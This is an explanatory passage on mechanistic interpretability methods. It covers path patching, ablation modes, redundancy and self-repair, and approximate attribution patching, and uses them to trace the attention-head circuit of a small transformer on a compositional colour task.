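Tang and colleagues mostly used path patching to ablate a head's direct input to one receiver, such as the Output Head, rather than its effect on the whole model. They did this in two ways. Keep-only-one-head keeps one direct input to the receiver and replaces the others with averages, to test whether that input is enough. Ablate-only-one-head replaces only one input, to test whether the receiver needs it.

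Two simple cases show why they needed both. In one, two heads carry the same information, A, and the receiver needs only A. In the other, head 1 carries A, head 2 carries B, and the receiver needs A and B.

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Both carry A; receiver needs A | One carries A, one B; receiver needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | works | works |
| intact | ablated | works | fails |
| ablated | intact | works | fails |
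| ablated | ablated | fails | fails |

When both heads carry A, either one is enough, so keep-only-one-head finds both. Ablate-only-one-head finds neither, because the remaining head still supplies A. When the receiver needs both A and B, one from each head, keep-only-one-head finds neither because neither head is enough alone. Ablate-only-one-head finds both, because removing either one breaks the receiver. With only two heads, keeping head 1 and removing head 2 are the same run, but the first mode attributes the result to head 1 and the second attributes it to head 2.

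Tang and colleagues used the keep-only-one-head mode by default and switched to the other mode when no head dominated. The default was enough for the heads that supply the Output Head's keys. They had to switch for the encoder heads behind its queries, because several heads seemed to contribute partial, complementary information.

This procedure still has a gap, as an invented example shows (it does not come from Tang and colleagues). Heads 1 and 2 both carry A, head 3 carries B, and the receiver needs A and B. If we write $h_i = 1$ for an intact head and $h_i = 0$ for an ablated one, the receiver works when

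$$(h_1 \lor h_2) \land h_3 = 1.$$

| Head 1 (A) | Head 2 (A) | Head 3 (B) | Receiver | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | intact | works | none |
| ablated | intact | intact | works | remove head 1 |
| intact | ablated | intact | works | remove head 2 |
| intact | intact | ablated | fails | remove head 3 |
| intact | ablated | ablated | fails | keep head 1 |
| ablated | intact | ablated | fails | keep head 2 |
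| ablated | ablated | intact | fails | keep head 3, or remove heads 1 and 2 |
| ablated | ablated | ablated | fails | remove all |

The default mode, which keeps one head at a time, finds nothing because every run fails. Removing one head at a time exposes only head 3, the receiver. Finding heads 1 and 2 requires removing them together and noticing that the receiver fails, though it still works when only one of them is removed. In this small example, removing both is the same run as keeping only head 3. In a model with more heads, it is a separate run that neither mode includes.

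The example is relevant to the search for the heads behind the Output Head's queries, because that search ended by ablating one head at a time. If two encoder heads had supplied the same part of the information equally well, the search could have missed both. Tang and colleagues did notice some heads with similar attention patterns and removed them together in later tests, but two heads can carry the same information without attending in the same way. They don't report testing every pair, which would have been feasible because the encoder's 16 heads form only 120 pairs and all 48 heads form only 1,128.

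Truth tables also oversimplify, because real heads can supply information partly or unreliably. Tang and colleagues measured how often the Output Head still attended most to the correct token, and the result can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The keep-only-one-head test also puts the receiver in an unusual state, because averages replace nearly all its inputs. A head that is sufficient under these conditions may contribute little when the other heads are intact.

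### How much redundancy there is

Tang and colleagues also removed heads from the whole model one at a time. No single removal significantly reduced performance, which they attribute to several heads supporting each step. They give no figures for this experiment. The result is compatible with their finding that some encoder heads are critical for where the Output Head attends. Those heads need not be critical for the answer, because Dec-cross-1.1 and Dec-cross-1.3 also write to the output. Taken literally, the result also implies that the model can do without Dec-cross-1.5, the head with the largest direct contribution.

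Accuracy can also hide damage, since an answer changes only when another token's logit overtakes it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) illustrates this in models that process images and text, examining heads that push a model towards the answer general knowledge suggests when a picture shows something else. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating all 21 such heads changed many answers, but for 85.5% of these, ablating any one head alone did not change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Even where the answer stayed the same, removing one of the leading heads lowered the expected answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Such heads each contribute part of the effect, and none needs to be a spare copy of another. A table of margins for the colour task would show whether its heads combine in the same way.

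The best-known case of redundancy comes from GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues identified the Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name into the output, and then ablated all of them at once. The logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. They then used path patching on the ablated model and found other heads that now wrote the name. They called the eight most influential ones Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like Name Movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two favoured the wrong name.

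Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the margin by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Removing them together with the eight backups had 1.9 times the effect of the separate removals added together, so summing single ablations would have missed almost half of the group's effect.

### Self-repair and its proposed causes

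In self-repair, later components compensate for an ablation by changing their output. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, because it could reward a network for having spare components. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. When they ablated its attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more to the predicted token. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still encourage it in models trained with dropout, such as Tang and colleagues'.

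McGrath and colleagues also found a second kind of compensation. Some late MLPs normally lower the predicted token's logit, and they lower it less after an ablation, which offsets part of the loss without a spare component taking over. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this into a measurement. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

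$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports resampling individual heads in several families of language models on ordinary training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, which was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. The paper concludes that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

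Part of it turned out to come from LayerNorm, which usually divides by a smaller number once a head is gone and so enlarges what remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the ablation, and no other component responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 15, and the ratio $S/S'$ of the LayerNorm scales before and after ablation is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. A 2% change in scale therefore hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this number as a rough indication. For one head they examined closely, the scale shrank on every token with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with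 resampling. They recommend either holding the LayerNorm scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation. Measuring the difference between two logits also reduces the problem, because 2% of a difference of 3 is only 0.06.

Rushing and Nanda also propose a more speculative idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a running guess at the answer and several heads can do the same job. The first head to do the job marks it as done in the residual stream, and if that head is removed, a later one does the job instead. They support this with heads that write less when their own output is fed back into their input. However, they also report anecdotal evidence that the model doesn't seem to compensate when previous-token heads and induction heads are removed. The heads in the colour task also move information about tokens and positions, so they may be closer to these exceptions than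 to the Name Movers.

Ahmad and colleagues disagree that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that the compensating components do the same thing before and after the ablation. To test this, they asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model they adjusted one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict, and measured how much later components contributed at each dose. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

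$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, they call the component a counterweight. For example, with $\text{own}_r = 0.4$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, it contributes −0.6 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$) and 0.4 with the signal removed ($\lambda = 0$). Someone who compared only these two runs would see the contribution change from negative to positive, as if a backup had switched on. Runs at intermediate values of $\lambda$ show that the change is gradual.

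Of the 81 later components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two others fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach on the name task followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but this doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which is a share of a different quantity. The results are good evidence that these components respond gradually, but weaker evidence for a general theory of self-repair, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 for their links to words for truth and falsity, and they accept that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

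Gong and colleagues start from a more awkward possibility, a backup that has no effect at all until another head is gone. They prove that such a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in every measurement of single heads in the intact model, including single ablation. Their solution is to remove a known set of heads $S$ first and then ablate each remaining head $u$. If $z_T$ stands for the logits after removing the set $T$, $z_\emptyset$ for the intact model's logits, and $\mathcal{E}$ for the size of a change in the output, the score is

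$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}).$$

A head gets a high score if removing it has a larger effect after $S$ is removed than before. In the example with three heads, removing head 2 has no effect while head 1 is present, but it breaks the receiver once head 1 is gone.

A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time when $S$ was the three Name Movers, compared with 60.3% for single ablation. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, and the figure fell to about 40%. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular, not to damage in general. The method needs an initial set of heads to remove, which researchers have to find by other means.

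In Tang and colleagues' model, self-repair by later heads can't explain every case of redundancy. Dec-cross-1.5 is in the last block of heads, and heads in the same block can't affect one another's output. If the model still performs well without it, the other heads in that block must already have been writing enough of the answer, unless the last MLP or the final LayerNorm compensates. Heads in the encoder and the decoder's first layer have other heads after them, so ablating one head at a time can't distinguish a duplicate that was already active from a backup that responds to the ablation.

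## Path patching and the connections between heads

Ablation measures how much a model's performance drops without a head, but not which of the head's connections caused the drop. In the colour model, an encoder head's output can reach the keys and values of every cross-attention head in the decoder. If the head is in the first layer, its output also reaches the eight encoder heads in the second layer. Replacing the output changes all of these inputs at once. Path patching changes the input of one chosen component and leaves the other connections unchanged.

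### One output, several routes

Path patching grew out of activation patching. In activation patching, researchers run the model on an original prompt and on a contrasting one, copy one component's activation from the contrasting run into the original run, and recompute everything that comes later. The resulting change in the output is the component's total effect. This total includes both the direct effect, which travels straight along the residual stream to the output, and indirect effects, which pass through later components.

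Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the difference with a network of two layers:

$$A(x) = f_0(x) + x, \qquad G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x).$$

The layers are $f_0$ and $f_1$, $A$ is the residual stream between them, and $G$ is the output. Let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = a^2$, with 1 as the reference input and 0 as the counterfactual input. For the reference input, $A = 1 + 2 = 3$ and $G = 3 + 9 = 12$. For the counterfactual input, $A$ and $G$ are both 0.

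The full expression is $G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output, so we can set it to 0 on some paths and keep it at 1 on the others.

| Paths that receive 0 | Input of $f_1$ | Output of $f_1$ | $G$ | Drop from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through $f_0$ into $f_1$ | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| skipping $f_0$, into $f_1$ | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| both of these | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
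| through $f_0$ straight to the output | 3 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| everything that leaves $f_0$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Replacing the whole output of $f_0$ lowers $G$ by 10, of which 2 is direct and 8 goes through $f_1$. The total alone doesn't show whether a layer affects the answer mostly directly or mostly by changing another layer's input.

Patching the two routes into $f_1$ separately lowers $G$ by 8 and 5, a total of 13, but patching both together lowers it by only 9. In $(2 + 1)^2 = 4 + 4 + 1$, the middle 4 is a cross term that exists only while both routes are intact. Patching either route removes it, so adding the two separate effects counts it twice.

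The two ablation modes can also give different sizes for the same connection. Ablate-only-one-head would remove the route through $f_0$ from the intact network, which lowers $G$ by 8. Keep-only-one-head would start with both routes into $f_1$ ablated and restore the one through $f_0$, which raises $G$ by only 4, from 3 to 7. The same can happen with real heads because softmax, LayerNorm and MLPs are non-linear.

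### The original procedure

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small. Their original prompt $x_{\text{orig}}$ is a sentence like the one about Mary and John, and the contrasting prompt $x_{\text{new}}$ replaces the names with three unrelated ones. The sender $h$ is the head whose output they replace. The receivers $R$ are the inputs that the replacement may reach, such as the queries of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. In slightly simplified notation, the procedure is as follows.

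```text
path_patch(x_orig, x_new, sender h, receivers R)

    new  = activations of all components on x_new      # pass A
    orig = activations of all components on x_orig     # pass B

    for each receiver r in R:                          # pass C
        patch    = copy of orig       # freezes every head
        patch[h] = new[h]             # except the sender
        recompute the MLPs between h and r from patch
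        saved[r] = r, recomputed from patch

    run the model on x_orig, component by component:   # pass D
        at a receiver r, insert saved[r]
        compute everything else as usual

    return the logits
```

Freezing the heads in pass C is essential because it keeps indirect routes through other heads out of the result. If the sender is in layer 3 and the receiver in layer 9, an unfrozen head in layer 6 would respond to the sender's new output and pass the change on to the receiver. Pass D lifts the freeze so that whatever the receiver influences can respond, and the change in the logits shows how much the connection matters for the answer. Wang and colleagues averaged this change, measured as a logit difference, over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

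Pass C recomputes the MLPs and LayerNorms, so a route from the sender through an MLP to the receiver still counts as direct. Direct logit attribution excludes such routes, so a head could have an attribution score near zero and still have a strong direct effect in path patching.

### Queries, keys and values as separate receivers

A receiver can be a head's query, key or value input. To test the key input, a researcher computes the keys from the patched residual stream and the queries and values from the original one. In cross-attention, an encoder head can send directly only to the keys and values, and a decoder head only to the queries.

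The distinction between queries, keys and values mattered at each step of Wang and colleagues' search. They first found four heads that supply the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name into the output. Patching all four connections together moved the Name Movers' attention from Mary towards the first John. Wang and colleagues then treated these four heads as receivers. Earlier heads affected them mainly through their values, and no head had a significant direct effect on their queries. The earlier heads included induction heads, whose keys were supplied by two previous-token heads. Wang and colleagues again found no significant effect through the queries, which fits the version of induction that uses K-composition.

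Path patching found these connections but did not reveal what information they carried. To learn what the four heads write, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from specially constructed sentences. Some of these sentences kept the positions of the names but changed the names, and others exchanged the positions. Let $S_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and let $S_{\text{tok}}$ be 1, 0 or −1 if the information about the name itself is correct, random or inverted. The logit difference was then roughly

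$$2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}},$$

with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference. So the four heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, and only secondarily which name it is. For this experiment Wang and colleagues went back to replacing whole outputs, because some of the later heads influence one another and path patching would have suppressed that.

### Three runs and a chain

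Tang and colleagues describe a shorter form in the appendix to their preprint, with a source and a target in place of the sender and the receiver:

1. In the clean run, they process the prompt normally and store all activations.
2. In the perturbed run, they hold the target's direct inputs at their clean values, except for the source's contribution, which they replace with an average. They record what the target now computes.
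3. In the evaluation run, they insert the recorded activation at the target and measure the effect.

The average replaces $x_{\text{new}}$, so three runs are enough instead of four. The two methods may also differ in how they treat MLPs. If all direct inputs keep their clean values and an MLP's output counts as one of them, the measurement excludes any route from the source through an MLP to the target, which Wang and colleagues would have included. The preprint doesn't specify how it treats MLPs. The choice could affect the results, since an MLP sits between the encoder's last attention heads and the keys of the decoder's cross-attention.

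To test the Output Head's keys, Tang and colleagues measured attention instead of the logits. They used the keep-only-one-head mode, froze the queries at their clean values and counted how often the Output Head still attended most to the right token. Attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so any loss in this test must come from the keys. Measuring the logits could hide the damage, because other heads might write the same colour. But the attention measure doesn't show whether the answer would have changed.

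A single connection is often too short to be informative. A first-layer encoder head may affect the Output Head's keys directly, through one second-layer head or through several. To isolate one route $A \to B \to C$, Tang and colleagues chain the procedure:

```text
clean = activations of all components on the prompt     # pass 1
B'    = B, with A's clean output as input
        and averages for all other inputs               # pass 2
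C'    = C, with B' as input
        and averages for all other direct inputs        # pass 3
run the model with C' in place of C                     # pass 4
```

According to the preprint, patching a chain of length $N$ takes $N+1$ passes. If $N$ counts the components, this agrees with the three runs for a single connection, and $A \to B \to C$ takes four. The preprint uses such a chain to find which encoder heads reach the Output Head's keys through the values of one second-layer head.

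### Testing many paths at once

These procedures score one connection or one chain at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the idea to a hypothesis about the whole network, which consists of a set $P$ of important paths and the claim that no other path matters. As in the worked example, they expand the network until every path $p_i$ has its own copy of the input, $x_i$. If $x_r$ is the reference and $x_c$ the counterfactual, they run the expanded network $G_T$ with

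$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = G_T(x_1, \dots, x_N), \qquad x_i = \begin{cases} x_r & \text{if } p_i \in P, \\ x_c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the hypothesis is right, this changes nothing. Let $\delta$ measure how much two outputs differ. The average unexplained effect of the hypothesis is

$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\right].$$

The average total effect (ATE) is the same quantity when every path receives the counterfactual, and the two together give the proportion explained:

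$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{AUE}(H)}{\text{ATE}(H)}\right) \times 100\%.$$

In the worked example, the total effect is 12. The hypothesis that every path matters except the route through $f_0$ into $f_1$ leaves 8 of this unexplained, so it explains 33%. The hypothesis that neither route into $f_1$ matters leaves 9 unexplained, so it explains 25%. A bad hypothesis can score below zero, because patching some paths may disturb the output more than patching all of them.

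All unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual, so that paths whose contributions cancel still cancel after patching. In a variant of the example, suppose $f_0(x) = -x$, so that $A(x) = 0$ for every input. With a reference of 1 and a counterfactual of 2, patching only the skip route gives $A = 1$ and patching only $f_0$ gives $A = -1$, so each path looks important. Patching both gives the correct value, 0. If the two paths received different counterfactuals, say 2 and 5, they would no longer cancel. Sharing one counterfactual also saves computation, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth and many of them repeat the same steps.

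### How much of induction the textbook account explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this score to test the standard account of induction heads. Their model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. It supplied positional information only to queries and keys, so position never entered the residual stream. They used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second.

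Each hypothesis was scored by the change in per-token loss on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out pieces of web text. A score of 0% means the hypothesis does no better than ignoring the two induction heads, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. A score of 100% means the loss stays the same on every example.

Suppose the text contains A B … A. In the textbook account, the induction head's query depends only on the second A, its value only on B, and its key only on what the previous-token head wrote at B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues restricted each input to these sources, first separately and then all three together, and added paths when the score was low.

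| Paths allowed | Values only | Queries only | Keys only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| textbook account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| other first-layer heads, at matching positions | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| a window of three recent tokens | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| one head's tendency to repeat tokens | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The first refinement came from the observation that several first-layer heads attend largely to their own position. Their output there is little more than a linear transformation of the token, and the induction heads could have learned to read the token from this output as well as from its embedding. Allowing these paths raised the scores for values and queries by more than 20 points each but hardly changed the score for keys. For keys, the refinement had admitted the other first-layer heads but let them carry only the token just before B, so the result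 suggested that earlier tokens also mattered.

They therefore tried a longer pattern, in which the model sees A₁ A₂ B … A₁ A₂ and predicts B. One first-layer head in particular attended to several recent tokens. A window of three tokens raised the score for queries and keys together from 52.5% to 59.5%, and the overall score to 55.2%.

To find out what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens on which the restricted model did better or worse than the full model. One text mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the full model predicted "Folk" by induction. The restricted model had a lower loss on "Jazz" because it was worse at induction. But it also did worse on names and other tokens that had simply occurred before. They concluded that one of the two induction heads also "parrots": it raises the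 score of earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever preceded them. Their results on subsets of the data support this, since the account with three recent tokens explained about 76% of the effect where induction helps and about 46% on repeats of uncommon tokens. Giving that head's keys access to the token at their own position raised the overall figure to 73.5%.

The increase from 28.2% to 73.5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a hypothesis that allows more paths restricts the model less. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the hypothesis with the lower unexplained effect only when both have the same number of paths. The differences between additions are more informative, since some helped a lot and others very little. The final version includes every path in the textbook account, so that account isn't wrong. But even in a model this small, it left out most of the effect of two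 heads that had looked like clear examples of induction heads. A circuit that names one main head for each step, like the one for the colour task, could be incomplete in the same way.

### What a high score can hide

The unexplained effect (AUE) measures whether a set of paths is sufficient. Suppose five identical heads decide the output by majority vote. Any three of them give an AUE of zero, although the other two do the same work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low AUE as evidence that the set is complete. The warning applies to the colour model, where other heads do work similar to the Output Head's.

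The result also holds only for the distribution of inputs tested. A path that contributes nothing on those inputs, or a pair of paths whose effects cancel, may matter on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that more varied data, regularization or a suitable inductive bias could help a result generalize, as could networks designed or trained to be easier to interpret. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes somewhat further by checking a circuit against a continuous range of inputs. Its method searches the values that components outside the circuit could take within that range, rather than fixing each at one value, for any that would push the circuit's output beyond a set tolerance. If none exist, the circuit is robust in that region. The guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of each tested input, so it wouldn't apply to a change like moving the function symbol to the front.

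Effects can also cancel across examples. If a restricted model has a higher loss than the full model on some prompts and a lower loss on others, their average losses may be nearly equal. Taking the absolute difference on each prompt before averaging avoids this, as does averaging the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Cancellation is sometimes useful. For example, balancing questions about which animal is bigger with questions about which is smaller averages out a model's general preference for common words.

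Another problem is the denominator of the proportion explained. Suppose a model has almost no loss on the colour task, and feeding every path another episode's prompt raises the loss to 10. A hypothesis that reduces the model to guessing among six colours has a loss of $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$, so its proportion explained is 82%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the loss of a random guess as the denominator in such cases, which would make the proportion 0%.

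### Automated and approximate versions

Path patching needs separate runs for every connection. The colour model has 1,344 direct connections between heads, counting queries, keys and values separately, which is few enough to measure every one. GPT-2 small has 28,512, and larger models have far more, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the search without approximating the measurements. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, the algorithm starts at the output and patches each incoming connection. It discards a connection if the effect is below a threshold and otherwise goes on to the connections further upstream. Redundancy is a problem here too. If two heads supply the same information, patching the first connection tested has no effect, so the algorithm discards it. The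 other connection then becomes necessary and stays, so the order of testing determines which connection ends up in the circuit.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried a simpler automation on GPT-2 small. They ranked its 144 heads by individual effect on prompts that end in a number and a hyphen, then added them one by one to the set treated as important. The first two heads recovered 72.8% of the effect and the first eight recovered 98.0%. Their counterfactual prompts always contained another number, so this search could not find heads that only detect whether a number is present. Two heads seem to do this, because adding noise to the number in their input made a numerical continuation less likely, but substituting another number did not.

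Attribution patching saves more by replacing the intervention with a gradient. A single backward pass gives the slope of the output measure $M$ with respect to every activation $a$. If patching would change an activation by $\delta$, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

In the worked example, $f_1$ has a slope of 6 at its normal input of 3. Patching the route through $f_0$ changes that input by −2, so the estimated effect is 6 × −2 = −12, as if this one path accounted for the entire output. The true effect is −8. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists several methods that score connections this way, including edge attribution patching (EAP) and a variant that averages gradients over intermediate points.

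Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied where the error comes from. They found that it depends mostly on how the rest of the network responds to the change, and hardly at all on the curvature of the patched component itself. The two kinds of curvature differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Their correction therefore adds the second-order term for the whole network, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$:

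$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta.$$

For the route through $f_0$, this adds $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot (-2)^2 = 4$ and gives −8, which is exact because $f_1$ is quadratic. The correction requires one more backward pass and does not require computing the full matrix $H$. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide $\delta$ into $K$ steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

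The correction was tested on language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The error below is for the five components with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
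| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the name task, five steps removed most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual completion, the correction made little difference, and the errors were still more than half the range of true effects. The article's text reports a 72% to 90% improvement from one step for attention heads, but most of the results in its main table are less favourable.

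Zhang and Wang also use the correction to decide which estimates to distrust. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate, which for the route through $f_0$ is $4/12$, or about 0.33. In a test on Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged components had such an error. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

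Even exact values for the effects of single components don't add up to the effect of a group. In the worked example, the corrected effects of the two routes into $f_1$ are −8 and −5, but patching both together changes $G$ by −9. Zhang and Wang leave out the cross terms because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. A newer method has the same limit. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured a small sample of components exactly and used the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. This works because errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign, and a component's error tends to recur on other prompts of the same task. On single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was spent on exact measurements alone. For average effects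 over many factual prompts, it was 75% to 79% lower than with uncorrected estimates. They note that low error for individual components doesn't make the resulting circuit faithful.

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, kept exact path patching but searched fewer heads. They adapted a pruning method, which normally shrinks a network by removing unimportant parts, to favour heads whose activations differ between the original and the contrasting prompt. They also kept the heads that the unmodified method selected, because some necessary heads behave the same on both prompts. Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average before patching, and the search then took 59.63% to 93.27% less time.

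For the name task in GPT-2 large, the faster search found only 92 of the 193 heads in the circuit from ordinary path patching, and its circuit preserved 68.3% of the model's logit difference, compared with 92.6% for the ordinary circuit. Across four models and five tasks, Andersen and colleagues report that the faster search preserved an average of 70.4%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary method. But overlap with the ordinary circuit is not a reliable measure of quality. For predicting gendered pronouns in GPT-2 large, the faster search recovered only about a third of the ordinary circuit's 73 heads, yet its circuit of 23 heads preserved more of the logit difference (79.7% compared with 73.9%).

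## The circuit for compositional induction, head by head

Direct logit attribution identified the Output Head but did not show how this head finds the right colour. The head's attention depends on the keys at the prompt's tokens and on the query at the decoder's current position. Tang and colleagues traced these two inputs separately, calling the heads that supply the keys the K-circuit and the heads that supply the queries the Q-circuit.

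Nearly every step of the search used the same score, the Output Head's attention accuracy. The article's text defines this as the share of cases in which the token with the most attention is the one the model writes next, but a figure caption describes it as the percentage of attention on the correct next token. If the model correctly writes blue next, and blue received 40% of the attention while red and pink received 30% each, the head scores 100% on that case by the text's definition but 40% by the caption's.

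### The heads behind the keys

For the keys, Tang and colleagues used the keep-only-one-head test with frozen queries to find Enc-self-1.1, a head in the encoder's second layer. Its attention pattern shows that each colour in the support set attends to the symbol that stands for it. In an episode where C means red, for example, every red attends to C. They named the head the Primitive-Pairing Head.

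An attention pattern shows which positions a head takes information from, but not what information it takes. By the second layer, each symbol's position holds the symbol itself, its position vector and whatever the first layer has added. To find where the useful information came from, Tang and colleagues patched paths from earlier heads through the values of the Primitive-Pairing Head to the keys of the Output Head. Enc-self-0.5, in the encoder's first layer, contributed the most. They named it the Question-Broadcast Head because it attends from each symbol in the support set to the same symbol in the question.

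The running episode shows why this takes two heads:

`A S B | A=red | B=blue | D=pink | B S D=pink blue pink`

The representation of blue at position 11 must encode that its symbol, B, comes third in the question. The model can't match blue to B directly, because that pairing exists only in this episode and so can't be stored in the weights. But it can match the B at position 9 to the B at position 3, since the two tokens are identical, and in an entry like B=blue the colour always comes two tokens after its symbol. The information can therefore travel from position 3 to position 9 in the first layer and from position 9 to position 11 in the second.

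The step from the Question-Broadcast Head to the Primitive-Pairing Head is V-composition, and the step from the Primitive-Pairing Head to the Output Head is K-composition.

The Question-Broadcast Head copies both the identity and the position of a question symbol, and path patching alone can't determine which the Output Head uses. Tang and colleagues hypothesized that the Output Head uses the symbol's place in the question, called the index-in-question, and tested this by tracing the index from head to head.

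### The heads behind the queries

The Output Head's queries come from the decoder, so the search for their source began with the decoder's heads. Path patching identified Dec-cross-0.6, a cross-attention head in the decoder's first layer, which Tang and colleagues named the RHS-Scanner Head. In this head, the start marker attends to the first colour on the right-hand side of a function definition, the decoder's next position attends to the second, and so on.

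The Output Head reads from the encoder's output, so Tang and colleagues next looked for the encoder heads that contribute to its values. They switched to the ablate-only-one-head mode and found that Enc-self-1.0 and Enc-self-1.2 were the most critical for the Output Head's accuracy.

Two encoder heads attend from the colours on a function's right-hand side back to its left-hand side. Enc-self-1.0, the Primitive-Retrieval Head, attends to the symbol that stands for the colour, and Enc-self-1.2, the Function-Retrieval Head, attends to the function symbol. Each copies the identity and position of the token it attends to. The journal version adds that Enc-self-1.4 resembles the Primitive-Retrieval Head but matters less.

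| Input under study | Method | Head found |
|---|---|---|
| logit of the correct token | direct logit attribution | Dec-cross-1.5, Output Head |
| keys of the Output Head | keep-only-one-head, queries frozen | Enc-self-1.1, Primitive-Pairing Head |
| values of the Primitive-Pairing Head | chained path patching | Enc-self-0.5, Question-Broadcast Head |
| queries of the Output Head | path patching from decoder heads | Dec-cross-0.6, RHS-Scanner Head |
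| values of the RHS-Scanner Head | ablate-only-one-head | Enc-self-1.0 and Enc-self-1.2, the two retrieval heads |

Path patching selected these heads, but their names come from their attention patterns. Tang and colleagues counted how often the Output Head's pattern held across all test episodes. For the other heads, they gave only examples, so it is less clear how regularly those heads do what their names suggest.

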